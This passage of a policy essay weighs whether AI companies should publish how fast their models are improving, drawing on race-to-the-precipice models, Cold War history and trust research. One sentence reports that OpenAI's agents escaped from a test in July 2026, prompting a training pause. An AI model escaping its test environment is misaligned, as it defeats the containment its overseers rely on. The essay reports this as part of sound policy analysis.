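| Outside evaluator | An independent estimate, and that evidence is missing | The same, and which evidence to ask for | The estimate, and which topics the company thinks are worth hiding |

The evaluator's row is close to what happened in November. AP (2026) summarized the finding for general readers by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. Most citizens will remember that figure rather than METR's restriction to well-specified tasks.

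A rival learns the doubled rate in every row except the confidential one, but never learns a usable method. Confidentiality therefore protects the company from competitors only to the extent that the rate is valuable to them, and citizens learn nothing. A company could also combine the arrangements by publishing the rate and its uncertainty immediately, showing the evidence to a regulator, and releasing the redacted passages later.

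### Who decides what is sensitive

In all four arrangements, the company can usually decide what counts as sensitive. It picks the measure, chooses the documents for the regulator, argues for a longer delay or marks the passages for removal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Amodei wants to slow a race his own company is winning.

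Even careful, honest staff will remove too much from what the company publishes. An employee who lets through a sentence that helps a competitor may be blamed for it, but nobody at the company faces consequences for withholding a sentence from the public.

An independent arbiter could correct for this. The company would have to justify each redaction, the evaluator could object, and the arbiter, who would have no stake in the company, would read the passage and decide. The US government has a similar appeals panel, which can overrule an agency's refusal to declassify a document. An arbiter would probably have restored the caveat missing from Anthropic's August risk report, because the caveat would have been of little use to a competitor. The analysis of bottlenecks is a harder case because it might help a rival decide where to spend its money, so an arbiter might allow only a summary of how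 soon any bottleneck was likely to slow progress.

A neutral arbiter would be hard to find, because anyone who can tell whether a training detail would help a rival has probably worked for an AI company or might want to work for one. Arguments over individual sentences would also take time, and a company that joined voluntarily could leave after losing one.

Giving each redaction an expiry date is simpler. Under Executive Order 13526, an official who classifies a document must set a date for declassifying it, normally within ten years and in most cases within 25. AI companies would need much shorter periods, and they shouldn't be able to grant their own extensions. If Anthropic's November redactions lasted six months, people could read the missing passages on 5 May 2027. That may be too late for some decisions, but readers could see whether the passages had contained trade secrets, and staff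 who knew this in advance would have a reason to redact less.

Appeals and expiry dates don't work on a deep secret. METR can list the evidence that Anthropic removed from its report, but if the company never showed an evaluator a document, nobody can appeal the decision to withhold it or set a date for that secrecy to end.

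## Whether knowing the pace makes rivals race harder

Companies' worry about competitors justifies hiding the pace, and not just the methods, only if rivals respond badly to learning how fast someone else is moving. Rivals might spend more, which would bring dangerous systems sooner, or skip safety work to keep up. The best-known formal model covers only the skipped safety work.

### A race in which everyone can see the score

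*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which Bostrom cited in his 2017 argument about openness, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

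A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. It therefore stays behind only if (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the other team to overtake, so it chooses the smaller of 1 and Δ/e.

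The danger comes from a small lead that both teams can see. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the other team could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the other team, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can choose full safety and still win.

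To find out whether secrecy would help, Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if each team knows only its own capability, and if no team knows even that. For two teams, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | e = 0.5, μ = 1 | e = 0.5, μ = 2 | e = 1, μ = 1 | e = 1, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 19% | 67% | 33% |
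| Both teams' | 42% | 23% | 67% | 42% |

A higher μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other, but the table contains an exception, which they acknowledge later in the paper. When e = 0.5 and μ = 1, letting the teams see each other's capability lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

The exception arises because the two kinds of knowledge are dangerous in different situations. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only when both teams are weak. Teams that know both capabilities take big risks when those capabilities are close. As μ rises, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close, so secrecy becomes safer.

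In the model, the race is safest when no company knows how advanced any company's AI is, including its own. Real AI companies can't choose that condition because they test their own systems. They can only choose whether rivals see the results, and in the model neither choice is always safer.

The model also covers only who is ahead and by how much, not pace. If rivals learn that the leader's pace has doubled, they will expect its lead to grow, and in this model a larger known lead makes the race safer. The case for withholding the pace therefore depends on rivals responding to bad news by taking more risks instead of giving up. People may well do this. In a simulated AI race, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that unsafe choices became attractive when they offered a chance to recover from a disadvantage. That finding came from exploratory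 analyses, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance would be.

### When the better team can lose

In real research, the stronger team sometimes loses. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the earlier model but adds luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))). Here m is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably a better score leads to victory. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 60% of the time when m is 2 and 98% of the time when m is 20.

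Learning a rival's capability can then either reduce or intensify competition. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one has little to gain from cutting corners, while states that discover they are close cut corners to win. When luck matters a lot, even close rivals gain little from taking risks, so public information is safer overall, but private information can be safer when the race is very decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the switch comes when m is about 6.

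Openness may do little harm even in a race where the better score always wins. With the same two values, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for such a race give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are private or public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states are likely to see a race as more decisive when they expect rapid progress. Defenders of secrecy could use this point in late 2026. If AI is speeding up its own development, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can catch up, and close rivals would have good reason to cut corners. But a more decisive race is more dangerous even when capabilities are private, so secrecy would at best reduce a risk that was already high.

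In both models, the public, legislators and regulators can't respond to what the teams reveal, and the teams can't make binding agreements with each other. The models therefore leave out the main benefits that advocates of disclosure expect. They also fix each team's resources in advance, so they can't show whether news of fast progress makes rivals spend more. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest studying agreements and freely chosen budgets in later work.

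### Rivals that hold back together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that can restrain each other. Each firm continually chooses how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and whenever the leading model is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The firms can agree, even tacitly, to move at speed g, because each knows that if it breaks the agreement, the other will start racing.

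Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm's internal progress stays hidden for a time L, until it deploys the model. A firm that secretly starts racing can build up a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. If g is 0.5 and the lag is six months, that is three months of full-speed development. What happens next depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety:

- If the danger is low, the firms race no matter how soon they could catch each other cheating.
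- If it is moderate, they can hold back together only if the lag is short enough.
- If it is high, they can hold back whatever the lag, because each is afraid of the disaster itself.

In the moderate range, the tolerable lag depends heavily on the danger. For example, if the disaster rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable lag about seven times as long. This calculation uses the values for profits, discounting and the speed of safety from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations.

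A company that wants to slow down if its rivals do needs to know whether they have, so seeing their pace can make it race less hard. This seems closer to how AI companies describe their own position in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international way to slow development, and that they said "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone.

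However, only the two firms need this information, and a trusted evaluator could tell each of them how fast the other is moving without telling the public. Fudenberg and Koh's result is a strong argument against keeping the pace secret from rivals, the kind of secrecy companies defend most often, but only an indirect argument for making it public.

#### Warnings that reach defenders too

Disclosure can also help people protect themselves. In Ding (2026), *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, a lab discovers that its model has a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders fix vulnerable software, but a rival may also infer from it that the lab has made progress. Labs with a valuable lead have the most to lose if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

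In Ding's numerical example, a public warning makes the rival speed up 61% of the time, but the chance of an accident still falls slightly because defenders act on the warning. If the lab gets a larger outside reward for warning people, the rival always speeds up and the chance of an accident rises. If the lab can instead choose between a public warning and a confidential report to defenders, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the chance of an accident falls more than six times as much. Ding chose the example's values to illustrate the model, not to estimate real risks.

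Ding also shows that if a lab's only benefit from giving a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt the lab too, its willingness to give the warning implies that the warning reduces the overall risk. This inference no longer holds if the lab also benefits from the publicity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing". If he was right, Anthropic's decision to publish is weaker evidence that publishing was safe.

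Defenders can use a growth rate to decide how soon they need to be ready, but they can't use it to patch anything, as they could with a report of a specific software flaw. Disclosing the pace therefore probably has a smaller immediate safety benefit than disclosure does in Ding's model, but it still gives rivals a hint.

### Christiano's estimate of the cost

None of these models gives a realistic estimate of the size of the two effects. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped start the evaluation project that became METR, attempted a rough estimate in 2023. He argued for publishing much more about what language models and agents built from them could and couldn't do, including detailed test results. He accepted that this might attract investment and speed up AI development.

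Christiano expected the benefits of sharing this information to come mostly from fewer surprises. Developers who underestimate a model are likely to protect it too lightly or test it badly, and governments respond mainly to abilities they can see. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk from AI by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times the harm from faster progress.

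He thought the harm was fairly small, partly because the people pushing hardest to build AI already knew the models well, so published results would mostly inform everyone else. These developers were also spending so much that more enthusiasm would speed them up less and less, because they were short of chips, trained scientists and other inputs. Kokotajlo later changed his mind about openness, partly because he too came to think that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could.

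Christiano's other reason was that some progress now comes at the expense of progress later, because people use up the easy improvements sooner. He guessed that speeding up AI agents by one day would slow later progress by about half a day, though he found anything from zero to 0.9 days plausible. He also thought a day would be worth at least twice as much once AI was powerful, since researchers could study real dangers and governments would be paying attention. On those figures, the half day gained later would roughly make up for the day lost now.

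This last reason is weaker in December 2026 than it was in 2023. If AI is already doing much of its own research, the valuable later days may already be here, and a delay next year can't make up for losing them. His point about insiders also applies less well to unreleased models. A competitor could try GPT-4 for itself in 2023, but OpenAI's staff can't try Anthropic's best internal model, so they may learn something new from an estimate of Anthropic's pace. On the other hand, the benefits of warning people have probably grown too, and by Christiano's ratio, the harm could be four times what he thought and still be smaller than the benefit.

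In a discussion of the argument, one reader worried that developers would compete for the best score on published tests of dangerous abilities, and suggested publishing only the highest score on each task across all models. This would show the public how fast the frontier was moving without naming the leader. But a company that was behind could still compare its own score with the highest one and see how far behind it was, so the suggestion would do little to stop rivals from speeding up because they are losing.

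### Secrecy in earlier technology races

#### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the US atomic bomb program in the Second World War, hid its progress from legislators far better than from America's future rival. Congress approved $800 million for it in 1944, but according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, only eight members knew what the money was for. When Congressman Engel complained that the War Department wouldn't give him details, Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, met him and two colleagues. By his own record, Patterson told them little more than that this was the department's most secret and most important project.

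Meanwhile, Soviet agents had "effectively penetrated" the project, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Its *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* reports that security officers opened more than 1,500 investigations into leaks. A Soviet physicist had also become suspicious when American journals stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

But the Soviet Union kept its own programme small during the war, even after it learned of the American project. Stalin ordered an all-out effort only in August 1945, after the United States had bombed Hiroshima. The delay was partly because the German invasion left the country with little to spare for a speculative weapon. Still, secret reports of American progress had much less effect than public proof that the bomb worked.

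The spies did save the Soviet Union time, one or two years by an estimate that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite. That gain came mostly from technical information, which a published growth rate wouldn't contain. American officials misjudged the Soviet pace. The historian Houghton writes that they thought the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953, and were wrong by almost four years.

Ignorance of a rival's pace also helped to start the American atomic bomb project. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take up the subject, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. By 1944, American intelligence had found that Germany wouldn't have a bomb in time to affect the war, but the project continued.

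#### Missiles and satellites

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief in a "missile gap" by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of missiles by 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the bluff backfired because the United States responded by building missiles quickly, and that a credible Soviet account of the true numbers might have prevented the race.

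President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because photographs from U-2 spy planes showed little sign of it, but his government, too, kept its evidence secret. John F. Kennedy then campaigned on the gap in 1960. The photographs covered only part of the Soviet Union, so they couldn't have settled the argument by themselves, but they would have given voters a reason to doubt that the gap existed.

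By late 1961, new satellite photographs had shown American officials that the United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the totals that year at 40 American missiles and four Soviet ones. Yet the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after its leaders knew this. Earlier disclosure might have weakened the political case for the build-up, but it seems unlikely to have stopped it.

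Publishing the truth may even have provoked the weaker side. In October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. Some historians think the announcement helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

The satellite race is better evidence for secrecy. Eisenhower gave speed low priority in the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then hurried and launched its own satellite within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race with its neighbours.

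After Hiroshima and Sputnik, governments that learned a rival was ahead began large efforts to catch up within weeks or months. Learning that a rival was behind did little to slow the Americans in 1944 or 1961. If AI companies behave the same way, reports that the leader is accelerating will speed up its competitors more than reports that it is slowing will slow them down. But those governments were reacting to a destroyed city and a satellite overhead, while AI companies would be reacting to an estimate of a growth rate.

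### How fast others copied reasoning models

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition, while its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason at length, and that o1 did better with more computing power, both in training and when answering. OpenAI didn't publish the details of its training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

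Other developers soon released reasoning models of their own:

| Developer | Model | Released | Days after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

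R1 roughly matched o1 on the same mathematics competition. DeepSeek also published R1's weights and described how it trained the model, so the method was widely available just over four months after OpenAI's announcement.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that an announcement can speed up rivals even when the developer withholds the details. Sixty-nine days is a short time to invent, train and release a new kind of model, and DeepSeek didn't start from nothing. In February 2024 it had already published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, and journalists had been reporting on a secret OpenAI reasoning project since late 2023. The announcement probably made competitors more confident in an approach some were already trying, but nobody knows how much longer they would have taken without it.

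Besides its pace, OpenAI also told competitors which approach had worked and roughly where to spend their computing power. The case therefore supports keeping methods secret, including broad hints about them, more than it supports keeping the growth rate secret.

Even with a good hint, not every company moved quickly. Anthropic had the same public information as DeepSeek but took more than three months longer to release a reasoning model. If nostalgebraist's explanation of Anthropic's recent acceleration is right, the company didn't get the full benefit of this kind of training until late 2025.

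### Responses to news in 2026

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, is a more direct example of a company reacting to news of success elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began on 1 September, after OpenAI researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They used a new internal model to work on the remaining problems, and its agents produced a solution in about 88 hours. OpenAI later realised that the rumour concerned work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee.

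The rumour contained no method that OpenAI acknowledges using, yet it changed what the company did within days. But the response was cheap by industry standards. The software developer Willison calculated that the text the agents produced across all the problems would have cost about $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI used an existing model on a new target, which isn't the same as training the next model sooner or skipping safety tests. And since Buckmaster and Alpöge hadn't published their work, OpenAI was reacting to a failure of secrecy rather than to disclosure.

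Other news in 2026 increased support for slowing down. Axios traces the growing pressure for government action to a series of company disclosures: in April, that Mythos could find hidden security flaws; in June, that Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's code; and in July, that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. The escape also led OpenAI to pause some of its training.

Government officials didn't all draw the same conclusion. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying "We can't pause", because China wouldn't. Bessent was worried about China's future pace, which he couldn't observe directly. Better information about China could strengthen or weaken that worry.

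### What evidence would settle it

Ding writes that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April changed OpenAI's plans. Soon afterwards, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives cybersecurity defenders access to its models, but the programme had been running since February. Giving defenders more access is also different from rushing to build a stronger model.

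The most useful evidence would be a comparison of each rival's plans just before a disclosure with what it did afterwards. Total spending is a crude measure because companies order chips and data centres far in advance and have many reasons to buy more. The start dates of training runs, and transfers of staff or computing power between projects, would show a reaction sooner. Testing the concern raised by Armstrong and colleagues' model would also require knowing whether rivals shortened their safety tests or released models with known problems. Companies have these records, and a regulator could ask for them in confidence.

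METR's publication on 5 November is a good first case because it gave competitors a clear estimate of Anthropic's pace but very little information about the methods. If OpenAI and Google moved training runs forward in the following weeks, and had not planned to do so in October, that would be evidence for withholding such estimates. Investigators should compare this reaction with how the same companies responded to Anthropic's product launches and mathematical proofs. If competitors react far more to those, hiding the growth rate would do little to slow the race.

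A single case could mislead, since many other things happened that November. Evaluators could get better evidence by choosing publication dates at random. For example, METR could assess a company every three months and toss a coin each time to decide whether to publish the pace immediately or at the end of the quarter. If rivals sped up or cut their safety testing more often in the quarters with immediate publication, the publication would be the likely cause. With only a few leading developers and four assessments a year, a small effect might take many years to detect, but an effect large enough to justify keeping the public uninformed should show up sooner.

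## How people respond to candour and to secrecy

People who fear the public's reaction predict that news of fast AI progress would cause panic, or at least bad laws. People who favour disclosure predict that anyone who discovers a secret about AI progress will stop believing the companies and governments that kept it. Researchers have tested both predictions many times, though mostly in studies of disasters, vaccines and official statistics rather than AI.

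### What people already believe

Even without concealment, most people seem to expect AI to improve more slowly than it does. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events that the leaders expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months.

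Some of the forecasts were far too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but the best score was 94% by September.

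Forecasters had done much better a year earlier. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Most other forecasts were also fairly close, but the median for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. The respondents chose to take a forecasting survey, so they probably knew more about AI than most people.

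The two results are consistent if the pace rose in late 2025, as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests. A forecast that extended the old trend would have been about right for 2025 and much too low for 2026. Superforecasters could read every public benchmark score and their forecasts were still wrong, so publishing the figures doesn't guarantee that people will use them.

The public doesn't always expect AI to progress slowly. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023 the median American adult expected AI to become general soon, and to reach human-level and then superhuman ability shortly afterwards. The survey didn't define any of these terms. A person can expect "human-level AI" within a few years without knowing whether models are improving twice as fast as they did last year.

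Public trust in the companies and officials who know the pace of AI progress was already low. In Pew Research Center surveys published in April 2025, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. About as many doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. Companies and officials therefore have less trust to lose than doctors, for example, and the public may not believe them even when they are candid.

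### What happens when people hear that AI is coming soon

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closest to testing the panic claim on AI itself. They randomly varied what 2,440 American adults read about when transformative AI might arrive, from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who read about earlier dates became slightly more anxious about losing their own jobs to automation. But they didn't meaningfully change their minds about when job losses would happen or whether the government should pay for retraining or a universal basic income.

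This is good evidence that a short message about fast progress doesn't frighten people much. But it also weakens the case for disclosure, because advocates want people to prepare for rapid change, and these respondents didn't become any keener on preparing.

The experiment is also getting old. It appeared in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, but ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* dates the survey to March 2024, before reasoning models and before AI wrote most of the code at leading companies. Respondents may not have believed the 2026 date. They also read a forecast, which is easier to dismiss than a measurement of what has already happened. Someone who has watched AI take over part of a colleague's job might respond differently to the same message today.

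### Whether people panic

Officials who withhold bad news often say they want to prevent panic. Disaster researchers have looked for panic and mostly not found it. The sociologist Clarke writes that people often help others in disasters, sometimes risking their own lives, and that films and officials have spread the idea that people in disasters trample each other.

In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) ask how panic involves the people in charge. They describe officials who fear public panic, officials who cause it and officials who panic themselves, drawing partly on their own research into the 2001 anthrax attacks, when someone posted deadly spores to American journalists and politicians. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive", and it rests on examples rather than a count of how often each occurs.

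Withholding a warning for fear of panic can be deadly. According to a note added in 2005 to *Fear of Fear* (2003), a column about how officials talk about risk, some officials and experts knew the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami might be coming and decided not to warn the public because they feared a panic. More than 200,000 people died. Nobody can know how many a warning would have saved, but it could have given people on the beaches a chance to walk to higher ground.

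Still, people can respond out of proportion to a warning without panicking. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and small children within five miles, about 3,400 people, to leave. Around 144,000 people left. They left in an orderly way, and many had good reason to doubt the contradictory statements from the plant's owner and officials.

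Disclosure can also start a rush when the first people to act gain at the expense of the rest. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise money. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day, and the bank failed. Each depositor acted sensibly, since a bank can't repay everyone at once.

News about the pace of AI mostly lacks this structure. People can't flee a growth rate, and a person who retrains as a nurse this year doesn't prevent anyone else from doing so next year. Shares are the obvious exception, because the first sellers get the best price. Otherwise people act on a trend like this through politics and career choices, which take months or years. The panic research concerns minutes and days, so it is of little use in predicting whether voters would support a crude law and regret it later. In 2026 the most visible reaction to companies'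 disclosures was growing pressure for governments to act. That pressure isn't panic, though people who oppose regulation may dislike it.

### What candour costs and what it gains

Even calm people may respond to frank information in ways the speaker doesn't want. In 2021, Petersen, Bor and colleagues compared vague messages about a vaccine with messages that openly described either its good or its bad features (*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*). The preregistered experiments had more than 13,000 participants, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

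Telling people about the vaccine's drawbacks made them less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy theories without persuading more people to get vaccinated.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison with AI, because most people can influence either only through politics. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, gave British participants either a persuasive message or a balanced one that covered risks, benefits and uncertainties. Participants found the balanced message about nuclear power more trustworthy, but those who read the persuasive message supported nuclear power more strongly.

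A company that wants support for AI this year may therefore lose some by being frank. That loss hurts the company, and a company that thinks its product is good for the world will believe it hurts everyone. For the public, though, a drop in support may just mean that people now know something relevant.

The gain in trust may not carry over fully to AI companies. A health authority that admits to side effects clearly speaks against its own interest, which is partly why people believe it. An AI company that says its models are improving twice as fast is warning the public but also advertising its products, and Sam Altman has already dismissed one of Anthropic's warnings as marketing. An AI company would probably earn more trust by admitting that progress had slowed, or by letting an outside evaluator publish the figure.

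#### Admitting that the figure is uncertain

A company may also fear looking incompetent if it publishes a range as wide as "between 1.3 and 3 times the old pace". *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, some also saw a range, and some read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

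Van der Bles and colleagues combined their four online experiments and found the following effects, compared with stating no uncertainty. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary.

| Form of the uncertainty | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A statement in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

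If you pick at random one reader who saw a number with no uncertainty and one who saw it with a range, the first will trust the number more about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. If the second reader instead saw the uncertainty stated in words, the figure is about 65%. The effect of a range on trust in the source was too small to distinguish from zero.

The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers each saw one of three versions of a story about unemployment. One version gave the rate as 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers of that version noticed the extra uncertainty but did not trust the figure or the statisticians any less.

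METR's range is much wider than that, which could matter. But in their third experiment, van der Bles and colleagues found no significant loss of trust when they described a fall in unemployment of 116,000 with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, which is proportionally wider than METR's. Writing the same uncertainty as "±99,000" did lower trust in the number. People's prior views about immigration didn't change how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures, which is reassuring for a subject as contested as AI.

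The participants were judging civil servants who had nothing to sell, and had little reason to care whether unemployment had fallen by 116,000 or 150,000. A reader whose career depends on the answer might find a wide range more frustrating. Even so, the results support giving a numerical range, such as "about twice, and probably between 1.3 and 3 times", over a verbal caveat, such as "roughly twice, though we are very unsure".

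### When people find out later

The experiments so far measure trust right after someone reads a message, before concealment could go wrong. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues added a second step in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022). In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective. The other half read that it was 50% to 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. Everyone then learned that the best new research put the figure closer to 40%.

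The two groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement. After the bad news, the group that had heard the confident version trusted the representative less than the other group did, by 0.34 standard deviations, even though the cautious announcement was also wrong, since 40% lies outside its range. Stedtnitz et al. ran a similar two-stage experiment with 2,165 people in December 2020. Giving a range did little harm at first, and it partly protected confidence in the vaccine when the outcome was worse than expected but still inside the range.

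Batteux and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of when false confidence preserves more trust. Before the bad news, the confident version's advantage in trust was only about 0.01 standard deviations. If a contradiction then leaves trust 0.34 lower, confidence preserves more trust only when the chance of a contradiction is below about 3%. The sample was small, though, and the true advantage could have been as high as 0.22, which would raise that threshold to about 39%. METR questioned the wording of Anthropic's August risk report within three months, so a company in that position should assume that the chance of a contradiction is high.

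These participants learned that an official had been overconfident, not that someone had deliberately deceived them. People who say that concealment destroys trust mean deliberate deception, and the evidence on that comes from real scandals.

#### The Tuskegee study

From 1932, the US Public Health Service followed about 600 Black men in Alabama, roughly 400 of whom had syphilis. The doctors told the men they were receiving treatment for "bad blood" but left the syphilis untreated, even after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s. The researchers published results in medical journals for decades, so other doctors could read about the study, while the men and most of the public knew nothing until the Associated Press exposed it in July 1972.

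In 2018 the economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated how the 1972 exposure of the Tuskegee syphilis study affected Black men's health. They compared older Black men with other groups, before and after the exposure, and compared people living at different distances from the study's victims. After the exposure, the men most similar to the victims went to doctors less often and died earlier. The estimates imply that the life expectancy of Black men at age 45 fell by up to 1.5 years. Alsan and Wanamaker also found more mistrust of doctors, but that evidence comes from a 1998 survey, so it can't show what people thought before the exposure.

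Mistrust can spread to people who had no part in a deception. In July 2011, newspapers revealed that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. The deception harmed ordinary health workers, partly because the Taliban used the true story in propaganda against vaccines. The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann later found that vaccination rates fell most in the districts where Islamist parties had the most support.

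Both scandals make the effect of secrecy alone look bigger than it is. The Public Health Service hid that it was letting men die, and people would have been furious even if it had done so openly. A company that conceals a growth rate hasn't necessarily hurt anyone. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a company that hid an acceleration, or a government that helped hide it, before a disaster people could have prepared for.

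The spread of mistrust seems more likely to carry over to AI. If people learned that one company had hidden how fast it was progressing, they might also stop believing its competitors, government testers and METR, including when they said that a model was safe. Trust in AI companies is already low, so most of any further loss of trust might be in the evaluators and regulators that people still believe.

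Omissions can do harm even without a scandal. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 61% felt that important information was missing, but about 91% said they couldn't understand the information they were given. These are people's own explanations, and sceptics may blame officials for doubts they already had. Still, a company that published its pace of AI progress as index points with a break in the slope might satisfy METR but leave most readers suspicious.

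### An experiment on the pace itself

Researchers could now test both predictions on AI without lying to anyone, because Anthropic really did write two versions of its August risk report. They would recruit people who hadn't heard of either version and divide them at random into four groups:

1. The first group reads an article about something else.
2. The second reads Anthropic's public statement that the speed-up was not yet a factor of two.
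3. The third reads the private wording, which adds that a higher figure seemed plausible.
4. The fourth reads the public statement and also learns that an outside evaluator received a fuller version.

Two months later, everyone would read METR's estimate and learn what the private version had contained. The researchers would measure trust in Anthropic, other AI companies, METR and the government at the start, after each stage and six months later. They would also ask people to guess how fast AI was improving, because candour achieves little if people are no better informed afterwards.

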